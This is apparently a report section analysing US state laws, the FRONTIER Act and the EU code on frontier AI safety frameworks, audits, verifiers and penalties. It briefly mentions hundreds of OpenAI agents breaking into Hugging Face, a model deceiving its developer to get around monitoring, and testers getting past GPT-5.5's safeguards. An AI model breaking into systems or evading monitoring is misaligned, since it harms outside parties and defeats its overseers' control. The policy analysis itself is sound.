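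Back-checks would work for some claims. A second team can repeat a test of Heron's biology skills if the developer has kept the same version of the model and the same settings. OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before the investigators arrived, so a developer would have to promise to preserve such models. A second team can also check whether a monitor covers every internal use. But it can't directly measure whether a risk is "very low". Honest experts may disagree about that, and paying evaluators to match each other would encourage them to agree even when their judgments differ.

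Whether an evaluator gains by being honest also depends on how often the second team checks. Suppose the evaluator who loses $400,000 on average by being harsh would lose $3 million if an accrediting body ended its career for covering up a failed test. If the second team repeats one test in five and always catches a cover-up, covering up costs $600,000 on average (0.2 × $3 million), so the evaluator does better by being honest. If the team repeats only one in ten, the average cost falls to $300,000 and the evaluator does better by covering up. Assigning evaluators independently would remove most of the $400,000 incentive to cover up, because a harsh report would no longer decide who got the next contract. No body currently has the power to accredit AI evaluators, so none can threaten them with losing accreditation.

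The Gujarati auditors also compared their readings with a limit that the state had set and could enforce by closing a plant. An evaluator who truthfully reports that Heron is below its biology threshold is relying on a limit that Heron's developer chose.

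## What the law requires and what it leaves to companies

Most of the new laws on safety frameworks make a company's promises binding but let the company write them. California, for example, can fine Heron's developer for breaking its own rule on biology, but it can't tell the developer what that rule should be. Illinois adds an auditor, and New York adds an office that can make further rules. The European Union goes further. Its code lists risks that every signatory must address, and its regulator can take a model off the market.

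### California enforces what the company wrote

SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics for a framework, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from models used inside the company. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but nobody has to approve the framework. Outside assessment is one of the topics, and a developer that rarely used outside assessors would probably satisfy the statute by saying so.

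The law requires developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish. If Heron's developer publishes a framework promising to test every new model for biological risks and then skips the test, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A materially false statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer can still avoid breaking a rule in its framework by changing the rule. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification. Read literally, this could let a company loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its justification weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the old published version was still in force on Tuesday. No court has settled the question.

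Developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the attack in which hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently without injuring anyone.

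Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual account of the incidents. AI lacks a public record of near misses, and these accounts would be a start.

The statute protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. In court, once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the statute doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell, so these provisions wouldn't clearly protect an OpenAI researcher dismissed for talking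 to METR.

SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. An earlier version included annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists further amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, made the internal-use assessments confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), so outsiders had a large part in starting the law. The analyses don't show who asked for each concession.

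### An auditor the company hires

Illinois restored the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

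Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. If Heron's developer sets its biology threshold absurdly high and applies it faithfully, the auditor can still find that it complied.

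The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules wouldn't remove the incentive that the Gujarat experiment exposed, because an auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

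California has regulated AI auditors without requiring any audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with Californian law must register with the state from January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials.

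Anthropic and OpenAI both supported these laws, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*. Supporting them was easy because the laws put duties on auditors and may help developers. Under one of the laws, an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq. On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also includes the ideas of placing the credentialed verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Neither idea has been put into effect, and California does not require any company to admit a verifier.

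### An office in New York

New York's law was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiators then replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes, and the prohibition was dropped. The law survived without this limit on what companies could release, and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, celebrated defeating "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill" in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

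Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers the same ten topics as California's law. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which gives the Attorney General slightly stronger grounds to object if a company writes only that its measures are "appropriate". They must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think it has happened. The penalties are the same as in Illinois.

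The larger difference is DIGIT, a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services. The big developers fund the office, which can write rules to carry out the Act and require further reports or publications. For instance, it could make developers send it their frameworks or publish more after an incident. It probably could not use this power to set a biology threshold, because the Act leaves thresholds to developers.

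A new state evaluation centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This could give the state its own technical opinion. But if the centre concluded that Heron's threshold was far too high, the developer wouldn't necessarily have broken any law, because the penalties are for failing to publish a framework that covers the required topics, or failing to follow it.

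Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in New York. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The state has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit for enforcing AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

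The federal government may try to stop these state laws. A December 2025 presidential order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. The order can't repeal a statute, but Congress could override the state laws, and one bill would do so if enacted.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

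The FRONTIER Act is the most complete American attempt to let someone other than the AI company decide what a framework must contain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day and nothing further. The bill will lapse if both chambers haven't passed it by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

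The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. Officials could therefore reject a framework as inadequate even if Heron's developer followed it fully. Large developers would also need an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois.

The biggest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a second, more demanding check. Each would hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

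Suppose a verifier thinks Heron will bring $20 billion in benefits a year, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion a year and Heron passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected harm is $25 billion and Heron fails. Nobody can currently estimate the chance precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even though the benefits may go to different people from those who would die. A verifier would have great discretion, so the choice of verifier matters a lot.

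The developer would choose the verifier, as in Illinois. But the bill addresses several problems that outside reviewers have had so far. The verifier would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get it softened before an official saw it. Anthropic and METR have no arbitrator for disputes over redactions, but under the bill officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought excessive, and the Under Secretary could read the missing passage before deciding.

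A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Today's evaluators don't face this threat to their careers if they are lenient. But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That protection might persuade more firms to enter a small market, but it would also remove a reason to be careful.

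If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's release, internal use or development. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

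Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted licensed verifiers for years, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That criticism seems right, because the adequacy requirement gives officials plenty of information about moderate dangers, but the power to stop a model applies only to extreme ones. Even if a verifier reported for a year that Heron's filters were inadequate, the developer could keep selling the model as long as nobody thought the danger was imminent.

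OpenAI backed the bill's mandatory outside audits in September but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Newsom has himself called for national regulation, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Replacing state rules with federal ones would be good for safety if the Under Secretary wrote demanding minimums and had the staff to enforce them, but bad if neither happened, because states could no longer fill the gap with their own rules.

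### How Europe wrote its code

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice explains how a company can meet these broad duties.

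Independent experts, rather than companies, wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. More than 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, universities, civil society groups and copyright holders. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and released the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

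Companies had better access than anyone else. The Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they would have to follow the code. Most other participants attended large online meetings and sent written comments. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that this gave the largest companies unfair influence over the text. The Commission had a fair reason to hear from developers separately, since they know what their engineers can do, but that reason doesn't justify giving their critics less time with the chairs.

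The requirement for external evaluation became narrower between the third draft and the final code. The first draft dealt with independent assessment in general terms. The third would have required signatories to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model, before putting it on the market, with exceptions for sufficiently safe models. The final code requires outsiders to conduct "model evaluations". An evaluator can therefore test whether Heron helps a novice make a pathogen without reviewing the developer's whole argument that the risk is acceptable. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's survey by reviewing an argument rather than testing a model.

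Heron's developer can still skip the outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when Heron is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find any. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Biology has so few qualified evaluators that the second case could become common.

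The chairs may have narrowed the wording because they concluded that too few organisations could do full risk assessments. Companies had special workshops, but that alone doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The chairs also kept provisions that companies might have been glad to lose. Signatories must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must stop or hold back if they judge a risk unacceptable, and they must give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. Companies still define the tiers of risk and what counts as acceptable, but a framework that left out loss of control wouldn't comply.

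Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with frameworks. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul when it signed, but under the code it can send one to the regulator without publishing it in full.

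### What the AI Office can do

The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code. Meta must show by other means that it meets the same duties, and it can expect more questions from the Commission. Signatories can show compliance more easily, because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a company. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model through the developer's interface, or access to the source code. The Commission can then order the company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A company can offer binding commitments instead.

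The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, but the Commission takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

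These rules let companies release a model without prior approval. Heron's developer sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks when it puts Heron on the market, and can then start selling it. The Office has to notice any problem and act on it afterwards. A recall works well if the model runs on the company's own computers, but does little once people have downloaded its weights.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Who decides what a framework contains | Who can check | Largest penalty |
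|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company, within ten topics | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The company, within ten topics | State office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The company, within ten topics | Auditor the company hires, and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
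| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not passed | The company, above a government minimum | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The company, within rules that independent chairs drafted | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

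A company's promise can become legally enforceable even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban, now over 80 years old, on unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. It normally presumes that explicit safety claims matter.

The FTC is now using this power to examine AI companies. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry doesn't establish that either company broke the law, and both may have kept their word.

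The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company violates it. The FTC also can't use the deception rule to make a company strengthen a weak promise. If Heron's developer openly said it monitored only half of internal uses, the FTC would have to argue that this was unfair. It would need to show a substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits, which is much harder before anyone has been hurt.

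SB 53 provides a more direct route, but it is unclear which document counts. Anthropic keeps the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for its legal obligations separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. If the Attorney General can enforce only the framework, Anthropic could miss a goal in the policy without violating its duty to follow its framework. It could also rewrite the policy without giving the public the justification that SB 53 requires.

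The legal separation between Anthropic's published framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy may not hold up. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the policy fits that description fairly well. The Attorney General might argue that a company can't exempt its main safety policy by giving it a different title. Anthropic would reply that the law requires one published framework and that it has provided one. Anthropic also has a legitimate reason to keep the two apart, because a company can be more ambitious in a document that doesn't expose it to a lawsuit for every missed goal.

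Whichever reading is right, SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy, because it also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the framework. If Anthropic claimed under its voluntary policy to have finished a security project that it hadn't started, the Attorney General could sue. The difference between the readings matters most for promises about the future, because an honest plan doesn't become a lie if the company later fails to carry it out.

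### Government testers without a veto

The British and American institutes have technical staff who could judge a framework's claims, but they do most of their work on unreleased models by agreement with the developers. The American institute, CAISI, has the task of testing for dangers to national security, particularly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British institute covers those and also studies loss of control and how well safeguards resist attack. Either can test a public model or one with downloadable weights without special help from the developer, as CAISI did with the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. To test an unreleased model, or a version without its filters, they need the company to give them access.

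Neither institute can block a release. If CAISI found that Heron gave novices serious help with a pathogen, it could warn the developer and tell other officials. The developer would decide what to do, as OpenAI did when British testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would change this indirectly by giving the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend a model. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a test result could reach someone able to act on it within days.

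A veto could make testing harder, because a company that feared a suspension might share less. Companies now give the institutes early access partly because a bad result doesn't automatically block a launch. The bill addresses this problem for the largest developers by requiring them to give their verifiers access. A government that wanted its own testers to have a veto would need to give them the same right of access.

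### Whether penalties make promises weaker

Lawyers object that punishing a company for breaking its own rules makes an empty rule the safest one to write. Suppose a precise promise to monitor every internal use would bring Heron's developer $2 million in extra business, and there is a 20% chance that it slips up and pays the maximum fine. If the maximum is a single $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $200,000, so the promise is worth making. If the fine were $1 million a day and the lapse lasted 90 days, the expected cost would be $18 million, and the company would do better to promise only "appropriate" monitoring. Larger fines make companies keep their promises, but also make them more careful about what they promise.

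Some evidence fits this objection. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative one in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic put its stricter language in the document that it doesn't treat as its legal framework. But companies were softening their texts before the law. In August 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, xAI changed its text from "immediately" notifying the police to saying that it "may notify" them, and Karnofsky began pushing to replace Anthropic's old policy in February 2025. Competition and feasibility explain much of this softening without any fines. The Future of Life Institute also found several companies publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. That counts against the objection, but only partly, because a fuller framework can still be vaguer.

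California requires a company to publish a reason for any material weakening of its safety commitments. That would deter a company that cares about its reputation, at least when the change is easy to understand. The requirement doesn't address a developer whose commitments were vague from the beginning. The penalty also depends on how serious the violation is, so a lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in testing should bring only a small penalty. Prosecutors could also treat lapses that a company finds and discloses itself more leniently than ones it hides.

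The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This reward would certainly encourage publication. But it might also let a company gain protection from victims' lawsuits by publishing documents with little substance. Those lawsuits are one of the few existing reasons for companies to be careful about harm to outsiders.

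The better reply is to limit how weak a promise can be. If the law required every framework to include a test for help with biological weapons, and stronger safeguards above a stated result, Heron's developer couldn't escape the fine by choosing softer words. The EU code does part of this with its list of dangers, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials do more. Somebody would still have to write the minimum. The FRONTIER Act would have companies build widely accepted industry practices into their frameworks, and SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum already publishes papers on what those practices are.
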